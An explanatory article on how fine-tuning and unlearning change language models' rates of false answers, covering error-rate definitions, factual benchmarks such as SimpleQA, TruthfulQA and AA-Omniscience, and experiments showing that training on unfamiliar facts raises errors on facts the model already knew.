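# How fine-tuning and unlearning change the rate of false answers in language models

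## What does it mean for a changed model to answer falsely?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Even the small models that researchers often experiment on have more than a billion weights. If a model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, it does so because training set the weights so that "Paris" is the likely continuation, not because someone entered that fact as they would in a database. The same weights also determine the model's grammar, its tone and whether it answers questions at all.

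Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Unlearning is an attempt to make a model stop giving out specific knowledge while keeping the rest. Both change the model's weights, and because the model uses the same weights for everything, changing them for one purpose can also affect how often it gets facts wrong. Researchers mostly look for this effect in closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from its weights, without documents or search.

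### How developers change the weights

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights in tiny steps so that it gets better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false and provides only examples of fluent language. The result is a base model, which can complete a document but makes a poor assistant. Everything developers do to the weights afterwards is called post-training.

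In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. A software company might do this so that its support chatbot uses the house style and this year's product names. In training by reward, which needs no example answers, the model generates several replies, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Makers of chatbots use this method to make them helpful and polite, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

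Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing hardware needed for either kind of fine-tuning, which makes them attractive to a small firm with a single graphics card. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights. One such table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), which together hold about 65,000 numbers. The model then computes with W + BA. Although W itself is unchanged, the answers depend on the sum, so an adapter counts as a weight change when studying factual errors.

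Developers usually use unlearning for legal or safety reasons. For example, someone might ask a company to erase a home address that its model learned from the web, when training a new model without that page would cost far too much. The developer puts the unwanted material in a forget set and material the model should keep in a retain set, then changes the weights to remove only the unwanted material. Because the model doesn't store each fact as a separate entry that can be deleted, the method has to change the weights until the answers change, which may also alter what the model has learned about other facts.

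### Correct, false and abstained

A model's reply to a factual question with one right answer, whether or not the model has been changed, is correct, false (a definite answer that is wrong), or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or writes "I don't know". OpenAI sorts replies this way, and figures in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* show why. For that paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

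| Model and instruction | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini gives nearly four times as many false answers as GPT-5-mini, even though its share of correct answers is slightly higher.

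Writers on the subject often call false answers "confident", meaning that the model answers without hedging, not that it has a high measured probability of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply looks certain, but three different dates from the same weights are almost certainly guesses.

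Hedged replies are hard to classify, and Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" do not cover every reply. A model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant, or answer "sometime in autumn", and graders still have to classify the reply. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an error but not as a hallucination. Fine-tuning that removed "I'm not sure, but" from a model's replies would therefore raise the number of hallucinations on that benchmark without changing any of the underlying answers.

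### What a weight change can do to a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model gave that answer before a change to its weights and no longer does.

The change may have removed the fact. In that case no prompt will get the model to produce "Oasis", whether the prompt rewords the question or gives a passage about the club that stops just before the band's name. Or the fact may still be there but be harder to recall. The model then answers the bare question with "The Stone Roses", but gives "Oasis" when it completes the passage or can reason for a while before answering. Finally, the change may have affected only whether the model answers. It could produce the name as easily as before, but it has become more cautious and replies that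 it doesn't know.

A model can also become more willing to answer, which is the more worrying change where false answers are concerned. For example, a model that never knew the fact might admit this at first, but wrongly name The Stone Roses after fine-tuning on thousands of examples in which every question gets a definite answer. Its rate of false answers has risen even though it has lost no knowledge. A model that has lost the fact and now abstains is less useful but no less truthful, so lost knowledge leads to false answers only if the model still answers when it doesn't know.

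A model's willingness to answer can greatly change its rate of false answers, even when its weights stay the same. The instruction in the last row of the table raised GPT-5-mini's false answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Correct answers also rose, by 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Prompting is different from fine-tuning, but if one sentence in a prompt can raise the rate of false answers by 56 points, training that changes the model's willingness to answer could plausibly change the rate a lot too. A researcher who saw only the false answers might mistake the result for widespread forgetting.

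Trouble with recall is also common in unmodified models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it in a context like the original text's, and as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction (for instance, two that give the club and ask for the band, and two that give the band and ask for the club). The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The method infers storage from behaviour, so it gives stronger evidence that a fact is present than that it is gone.

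A related failure occurs when a model has to apply what it knows. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was meant. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of the errors involved facts that the model got right when asked about them separately. By itself, then, a wrong answer after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the training destroyed any knowledge.

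### Why an unmodified model already gets facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the best-known account of where false answers come from. Part of it is a mathematical argument about pre-training. Any model that generates statements can also be used to classify them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this classifier. That error rate can be very low for spelling, which has patterns to learn, but the classifier can do no better than chance on the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, because there is no pattern to learn from.

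How many such people are there? Here the argument borrows an idea from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations so far that had occurred exactly once. If many birthdays appear a single time in the training text, many others presumably don't appear at all. A base model imitates text in which birthdays mostly come with dates attached, so it supplies a date for those people too. For arbitrary facts of this kind the paper derives, with probability of at least 99%,

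false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the actual frequencies in the text. With s at 20%, 100 million examples and δ at zero, the floor comes to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues round this to the rule that if 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. Capitals of countries appear over and over, s is close to zero, and models rarely miss them.

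This stylized setting assumes error-free training text, unconnected facts, and a single way of writing each fact. Real text contains errors that base models copy, so actual rates may well be higher. The floor also holds only for models with a small δ, which pre-training tends to produce but post-training need not. A program that answered from a fixed list of correct answers and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Post-training can therefore take a model below the floor by teaching it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions.

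"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the false answers that remain after post-training to tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstention, so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point it would not get by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. If a wrong answer lost L points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. This argument about incentives is less rigorous than the paper's mathematics. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations; the claim is that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, and so end up with models that guess.

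Every model used in experiments on fine-tuning or unlearning already gives some false answers, so measuring the effect of the change requires comparing the model's rate of false answers on the same questions before and after. If a model answers 25% of the questions falsely before fine-tuning and 30% after, the effect to explain is 5 percentage points.

### What authors mean by "hallucination"

Most of the research reports its results as rates of "hallucination", a word with no settled meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace its use from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to document summaries and then to factual error in general. In their example, a model is given a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has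 no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on factual questions might not, because it is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that without a stated standard of truth, it is unclear what a method that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced.

The disagreement over closed-book questions is narrower but still matters. OpenAI counts any plausible false statement as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts only output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it after the 2024 Paris games which Summer Olympics was the most recent. If the model names Tokyo, its answer is wrong but is not a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition. This definition has an odd consequence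 for unlearning. If a developer trains a model to give an invented answer in place of the true one, the invented answer agrees with the training data and so does not count as a hallucination.

Research on fine-tuning often uses "hallucination" in a narrower sense. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the word only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trace this usage to earlier work, including *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how new facts in the training data affect a model's use of the knowledge it already has.

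An invented example shows how much the counts can differ. A model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. After fine-tuning, 10 of the 60 right answers become wrong, 5 of the 30 wrong answers become right, and all 10 abstentions become wrong guesses. The share of all questions answered falsely rises from 30% to 45%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' definition, the hallucination rate is 10 out of the 60 questions the model originally got right, or about 17%, and the 10 new guesses are not counted.

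## How is the rate of false answers measured?

To measure how a weight change affects the rate of false answers, researchers count a model's correct answers, false answers and abstentions before and after the change. They then divide the number of false answers by a total, but papers differ in which total they use.

### Three error rates from the same replies

If c is the number of correct replies, f the number of false ones and a the number of abstentions, then

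accuracy = c / (c + f + a)

false answers over all questions = f / (c + f + a)

false answers over attempted questions = f / (c + f)

false answers over questions not answered correctly = f / (f + a)

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, fine-tuning makes a model answer 180 questions that it used to abstain from, and it gets all of them wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 |
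| False | 200 | 380 |
| Abstained | 200 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| False answers over all questions | 20% | 38% |
| False answers over attempted questions | 25% | 38.8% |
| False answers over questions not answered correctly | 50% | 95% |

A paper that reported only accuracy would show no effect. The same 180 false answers raise the three error rates by 18, 13.8 and 45 points.

The rate over all questions measures how often asking a question leads to a false answer, while the rate over attempted questions shows how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. The last rate measures how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, so it changes most when the model becomes more or less willing to guess. It can also rise when the results improve. If fine-tuning had left the model with 800 correct answers, 180 false ones and 20 abstentions,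 users would get more correct answers and slightly fewer false ones than before, yet the last rate would rise from 50% to 90%. The rate over attempted questions leaves out abstentions, so a model that answers ten questions, nine of them correctly, and declines the other 990 has an error rate of only 10%. Readers can calculate any of these rates if a paper reports the numbers of correct answers, false answers and abstentions.

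### Short questions with one right answer

TriviaQA, which Joshi and colleagues released in 2017, has about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts and collected from quiz websites. It was originally a reading test and came with documents that contain the answers. In closed-book tests, researchers leave the documents out, so the model has to answer from memory. A program converts the reply to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles, and checks whether the result matches the reference answer or a listed alias, so "USA" is accepted for "United States". The usual score is the share of replies that match.

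TriviaQA is useful for detecting forgetting because it covers many subjects and even small models know many of the answers. However, "I don't know" counts as a non-match, just as a wrong name does. On the invented test, a researcher who treated every non-match as a false answer would report 40% both before and after. Strict matching can also reject a right answer because of its wording, which becomes a problem when fine-tuning changes how the model writes.

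SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, counts abstentions separately. People wrote short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, and a second person answered each one independently. OpenAI kept a question only if the two people agreed and at least one attempt by its own models had failed. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI also computes an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. On the invented test, the F-score would fall only from 66.7% to 60.6% while the number of false answers nearly doubled.

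The choice of rate matters for real results too. In the SimpleQA runs in the previous section, false answers made up 79% of o4-mini's attempts and 57% of GPT-5-mini's. As a share of the questions each model did not answer correctly, they made up 97% and 25%.

OpenAI chose difficult questions for SimpleQA, so the benchmark probably overstates how often a model gets everyday questions wrong. It is also poorly suited to measuring forgetting in a weak model. A model that gets 5% of the 4,326 questions right has only about 216 correct answers to lose, and some of those will be lucky guesses.

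A language model can grade another model's replies without solving the problems itself, because it is given the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A small grader with 1.7 billion weights scored 0.97 when it compared replies with the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, scored 0.72 when it judged the replies without it.

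Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test aimed more directly at guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

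A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it would need to check a table counts as not attempted. With p for partly correct replies and i for incorrect ones, the two main scores are

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

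Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the last of the three error rates above, with partly correct replies added to the denominator. The index takes off a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. On the invented test, the index would fall from 40 to 22. A model that abstained every time would score zero, yet that would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

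At launch, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions falsely. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22% of all questions falsely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

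Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among its published leaders, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59% correct answers and 5% false ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions falsely. Ranking these two models by accuracy alone would put Claude Fable 5.1 first, although it gives over four times as many false answers.

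AA-Omniscience is better than TriviaQA for studying guessing, but its prompt explicitly allows the model to abstain, and ordinary users' prompts rarely do. A fine-tuned model might abstain when given that permission but still guess freely without it.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures a different kind of error, the "imitative falsehood". This is a false answer that a model gives because it has learned human writing well, including the superstitions in it. The test has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors being made of glass.

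To find such questions, they tested drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An outside checker picked the true answer from a pair for 100 of the questions and disagreed with their answer on 7%, though they suspect some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

In the main version of the test, the model writes a free answer, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore be scored as perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues also score whether each answer is informative. Of the best model's answers, 58% were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%. Fine-tuning that made a model refuse more questions could raise its truthfulness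 score while making it less useful.

People marked the answers in the original experiments. As a cheaper alternative, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers to act as a judge. Its labels matched those of human markers on 90–96% of answers from models whose answers it had not been trained on. That is good enough to separate a poor model from a good one, but less reassuring when the effect of fine-tuning is 3 points, since the judge may make different mistakes on answers from before and after fine-tuning.

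TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice scores, which use the probability P that a model assigns to each reference answer after the question. The model writes nothing and cannot abstain. MC1 offers one true answer and four or five false ones, and MC2 allows several true answers:

MC1 = share of questions on which the true answer has the highest P

MC2 = sum of P over the true answers / sum of P over all the answers, averaged over questions

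Suppose the true answers to a question have relative probabilities of 6 and 3, and the false ones 8 and 1. The model's MC2 score is 9/18, or 50%. If MC1 uses the true answer with relative probability 6, the model's MC1 score is 0, because a false answer has 8. Fine-tuning can change the MC2 score by shifting probability between true and false answers, even if the model's first choice stays the same.

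TruthfulQA evidently tests something other than how much a model knows. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better on the trivia but worse on the originals. The trend on the original questions has since reversed, and the most capable models now often score highest, but the questions still cover general knowledge thinly and avoid very specific facts. A model could therefore forget thousands of dates and place names in fine-tuning and keep its score, or gain points just by learning to debunk popular myths.

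### What the answer options give away

Many researchers now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. The UK government's version of *TruthfulQA*, for example, asks for a letter and reports accuracy. Seeing all the options means a model can rule some out without knowing the answer, as students do in exams. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. Two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so both must be wrong because only one option can be right.

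Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) estimates that a test-taker could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question, by crossing out certain answer options and looking for the odd one out. Turner also found questions whose answers depend on an unstated date, such as when the most recent pandemic occurred. Another question, "What's on your mind right now?", has little to do with misconceptions.

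In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They chose the false answer by hand to express the misconception, and matched its length and format to the true one where they could. They recommend the new version but think older results are probably sound, because models scored similarly on both and nearly all did better with two options. They argue that if the extra options gave away the answer, capable models should have done better with more of them. This argument is weakened by the fact that blind guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

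The problem remained after the revision. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on half of the new pairs without showing it the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the other half. This is a problem for studies of fine-tuning, because training can raise the score a long way without making a model more truthful. The result doesn't show that ordinary models take the same shortcut when they are given the question.

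Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, traced part of the leak to simple features of the wording. A classifier using six of them, including length, hedging and the number of negations, distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. The number of negations mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. This is partly unavoidable, because the truthful answer to a question about a myth is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs on which the classifier does little better than chance. Until researchers adopt a subset like this, fine-tuning that makes a model favour cautious, negative statements may be mistaken for an improvement in truthfulness.

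### HaluEval and the difference between spotting and stating

HaluEval (2023) tests whether a model can recognise a false answer. Its question-answering part pairs each correct answer with a plausible false one written by ChatGPT. In the original task, the model receives some background text, a question and one answer, and classifies the answer as hallucinated or not. The score is the share of answers it classifies correctly.

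*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses the name "hallucination rate" for two different measures. One is the share of wrong picks when the model is shown a question with two answers and asked which is correct. A model that always guessed would score about 50%. The other is the share of untruthful free-form answers on TruthfulQA. The two percentages are not comparable, because only the second counts falsehoods that the model itself wrote.

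Recognising a false answer is often easier than producing the right one. A model might pick "Oasis" from a pair but be unable to produce the name unaided, so HaluEval can miss a loss of recall. Its false answers are also much longer than its true ones, averaging 11.2 words against 2.3, as Namjoo and colleagues confirmed. Turner found that labelling every answer of more than 27 characters false was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning could therefore improve a model's HaluEval score by making it favour short answers, or ruin the score by making it favour long ones.

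### Testing facts that the model already knew

Public benchmarks use the same questions for every model, so they are good for comparing models. Measuring what one model lost through fine-tuning or unlearning requires a different test, with questions that the model could answer beforehand.

To build a set of held-out known facts, the researcher asks the unmodified model a large pool of questions, several times each, and keeps those it answers correctly with some consistency. (Gekhman and colleagues' SliCK method grades how reliably a model knows each fact.) The researcher then removes any fact that appears in the new training data and asks the remaining questions again after fine-tuning or unlearning. Any question the model now gets wrong or declines to answer is one it used to answer correctly.

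Overall accuracy can stay the same despite such losses. In the invented test, the model gave 600 correct answers both times, but it could have lost 100 facts and gained 100 others.

Asking each question only once would make the loss look larger than it is. Suppose that 50 of the 600 correct answers were guesses with a one-in-five chance of being right. If the model guesses again on the second run, about 40 of them will be wrong, and the measured loss will be nearly 7% even though no knowledge has been lost. Asking each question several times removes most of these guesses, and running the unmodified model again on the finished set shows how many remain.

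A test of known facts, like Kaplan and colleagues' definition of hallucination, leaves out new guesses, so the researcher also has to ask about facts the model did not know. Comparing models is also harder, because each is tested on its own set of known facts. A large model's set will include more obscure facts, which may be easier to lose. If a large model loses 10% of its set and a small model loses 5%, the large model does not necessarily forget more readily.

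A model may have seen public questions in training and memorised the answers. To check for this, Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and compares scores on the two groups. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, so there is little sign so far that models have memorised the answers. Fine-tuning data can still contain benchmark questions, and a researcher who doesn't check for them may mistake memorised answers for knowledge that the model kept through fine-tuning.

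## Does teaching a model new facts make it wrong about facts it knew?

In controlled experiments, teaching a model new facts makes it wrong about some facts it knew. In the study that started this line of work, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on many versions of a dataset, varying the share of facts that were new to it. As the model learned the new facts, it gave wrong answers about more of the facts it had known before. The size of this effect depends on how long the training runs and what else is in the data.

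### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model, on questions from EntityQuestions. This public dataset contains questions made from Wikidata database entries, such as "Where is Benedict located?" Each kind of question (where something is, who founded it) is called a relation. They trained the model on 12 relations and kept seven others for a separate test. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test from what it already knew.

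To measure the model's existing knowledge, the researchers used a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question, they made ten prompts, each opening with four example questions with answers about the same relation. They recorded the model's most likely answer to each prompt, then generated 16 more with some randomness in the choice of words. This gave 170 answers per question, and they categorized each question by how many were correct.

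| Category | Rule | Example | Share of training pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 most likely answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some of the 10 are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None of the 10 is correct, but at least one of the 160 random answers is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
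| Unknown | None of the 170 is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

It seems to be rare for a model to know a fact and still miss it 170 times, because even after fine-tuning the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When the researchers read 100 of the answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference.

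Every training set contained 6,142 questions, and the share of Unknown ones ranged from none to all. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model had learned every training answer. The researchers also noted the early-stopping point, the epoch at which the model did best on a separate set of development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

### The harm comes once the model has learned the new facts

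PaLM 2-S learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the known training examples but only a small share of the Unknown ones. The Unknown examples had done almost no damage by then, since a model trained on only the known examples from the same set scored about the same. After 50 epochs, the model trained on the full set did clearly worse than the one trained on only the known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Sets with more Unknown facts also had fewer known ones, but that can't explain the gap because both models trained on the same known examples.

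Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. Each cell gives accuracy at early stopping and after 50 epochs, in that order.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
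| Natural mix | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |

The model trained only on Unknown facts ended up wrong on 44% of the questions it had known best. Its overall accuracy fell by only 11.7 points, partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown to begin with, and its accuracy on those was already low. Going by the results for each category, the model gave about 1,420 more wrong answers to HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions, which was partly offset in the overall figure by about 200 fewer wrong answers to the others.

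The best training set was made up of MaybeKnown facts rather than the most familiar ones. Training on it raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, and barely lowered accuracy on other types of question. A developer who kept only the facts a model was surest of would lose this benefit.

### How much each new fact costs

Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every epoch, along with how many training examples the model had learned by then, and fitted a straight-line formula:

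accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples learned so far, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). Learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a Known one raises it.

Suppose half of the training set is Unknown. Once the model has learned the known half, learning all of the Unknown half raises U from 0 to 0.5, so the formula predicts a loss of 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the actual run, accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The match is a little lucky, since the model had already learned some Unknown examples by early stopping. The formula also puts both accuracies about 2.4 points too low, so here it predicts the change in accuracy better than accuracy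 itself. The model answered every test question in this run, so its rate of false answers rose by the same 4.2 points.

Accuracy also fell on the seven relations that were not in the training data. For these the formula is 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U, with an R-squared of 0.95, so each new fact lowered accuracy a little over a third as much as it did on the trained relations. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model wrong about who founded a company. The researchers had removed five other relations from this test because they were too similar to the training questions (place of death, for example, when the model had trained on place of birth), which makes the result more convincing.

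### Newer models show the same pattern

These results all came from one model. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

The small Qwen model's accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. The training data contained only definite answers, so the errors were presumably false answers rather than abstentions. If so, the false-answer rate on well-known facts roughly tripled, from 7% to 22%. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts alone,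 its accuracy didn't fall like this and finished at about 96%. The two larger models finished at 85–86%, 11–12 points below the same models trained on known facts alone.

The 15-point figure is specific to this set-up. Kaplan and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, based partly on how many hallucinations it caused. A different rate would probably give a different figure.

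The models lost more accuracy on facts they knew less firmly. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell by about 21 points in the small model and 18–19 in the larger two. The pattern was reversed in Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown-only run, where accuracy fell by 40 points on HighlyKnown questions and 16 on MaybeKnown ones. One possible reason is that Kaplan and colleagues' training data included thousands of HighlyKnown facts, which may have protected others like them. Training on known facts alone also did narrow damage, cutting the small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from around 16% to 4–5%, while the mixture with Unknown facts left it at about 14%.

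### Which facts and tasks suffer most

Nobody can be sure which real facts a model saw in pre-training, so Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, reworded up to 50 times, to teach it those facts. They then used half of the 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half as the source of test questions. They left the remaining 1,000 people out of the first training, so the model did not know the facts about them.

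The comparison model was trained on questions about all four attributes of known people. Each of four other models was trained the same way, except that its questions on one attribute were about unknown people. The results after three epochs were as follows.

| Attribute taught with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute | Mean change on the other three | Accuracy on real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
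| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | −1.7 points | 19.9% → 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | −1.7 points | 19.9% → 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% → 24.4% | −1.0 points | 19.9% → 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | −1.6 points | 19.9% → 14.3% |

Learning new facts mostly harms accuracy on questions of the same kind. Accuracy on the other attributes barely changed, probably because the model was still being trained on them for known people. Accuracy on real-world questions, which had no such training, fell by 2 to 6 points. But Dang and colleagues had picked real-world questions that the model could answer at least some of the time before training, and even the comparison model got only a fifth of them right. Something other than the unknown facts, perhaps the earlier training on invented biographies, seems to have done more harm to the model's real-world knowledge.

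A small batch made up entirely of unfamiliar facts can do more harm than a larger batch that includes familiar ones. Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown facts. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply once unknown facts made up most of the questions. When they also removed the remaining known questions about that attribute, accuracy dropped sharply even if only a small share had been replaced. Some of that drop may come from having too little training data on the attribute, since few questions about it were left and none concerned familiar people.

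The model was then tested on 12 tasks that required it to recall a fact and reason from it, such as working out the tenth anniversary of someone's death. Training the model on one of these tasks with unknown people cut its accuracy on that task by 31 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the anniversary task fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. Some of the smaller drops are worse than they look. Accuracy on whether two people attended the same university fell from 77.7% to 56.2%, but guessing gets about half of these yes-or-no questions right. Accuracy on other reasoning tasks hardly changed. Accuracy on plain factual questions sometimes fell more, and for people's majors it dropped from 29.7% to 15.7% after the model was trained to compare the majors of unknown people.

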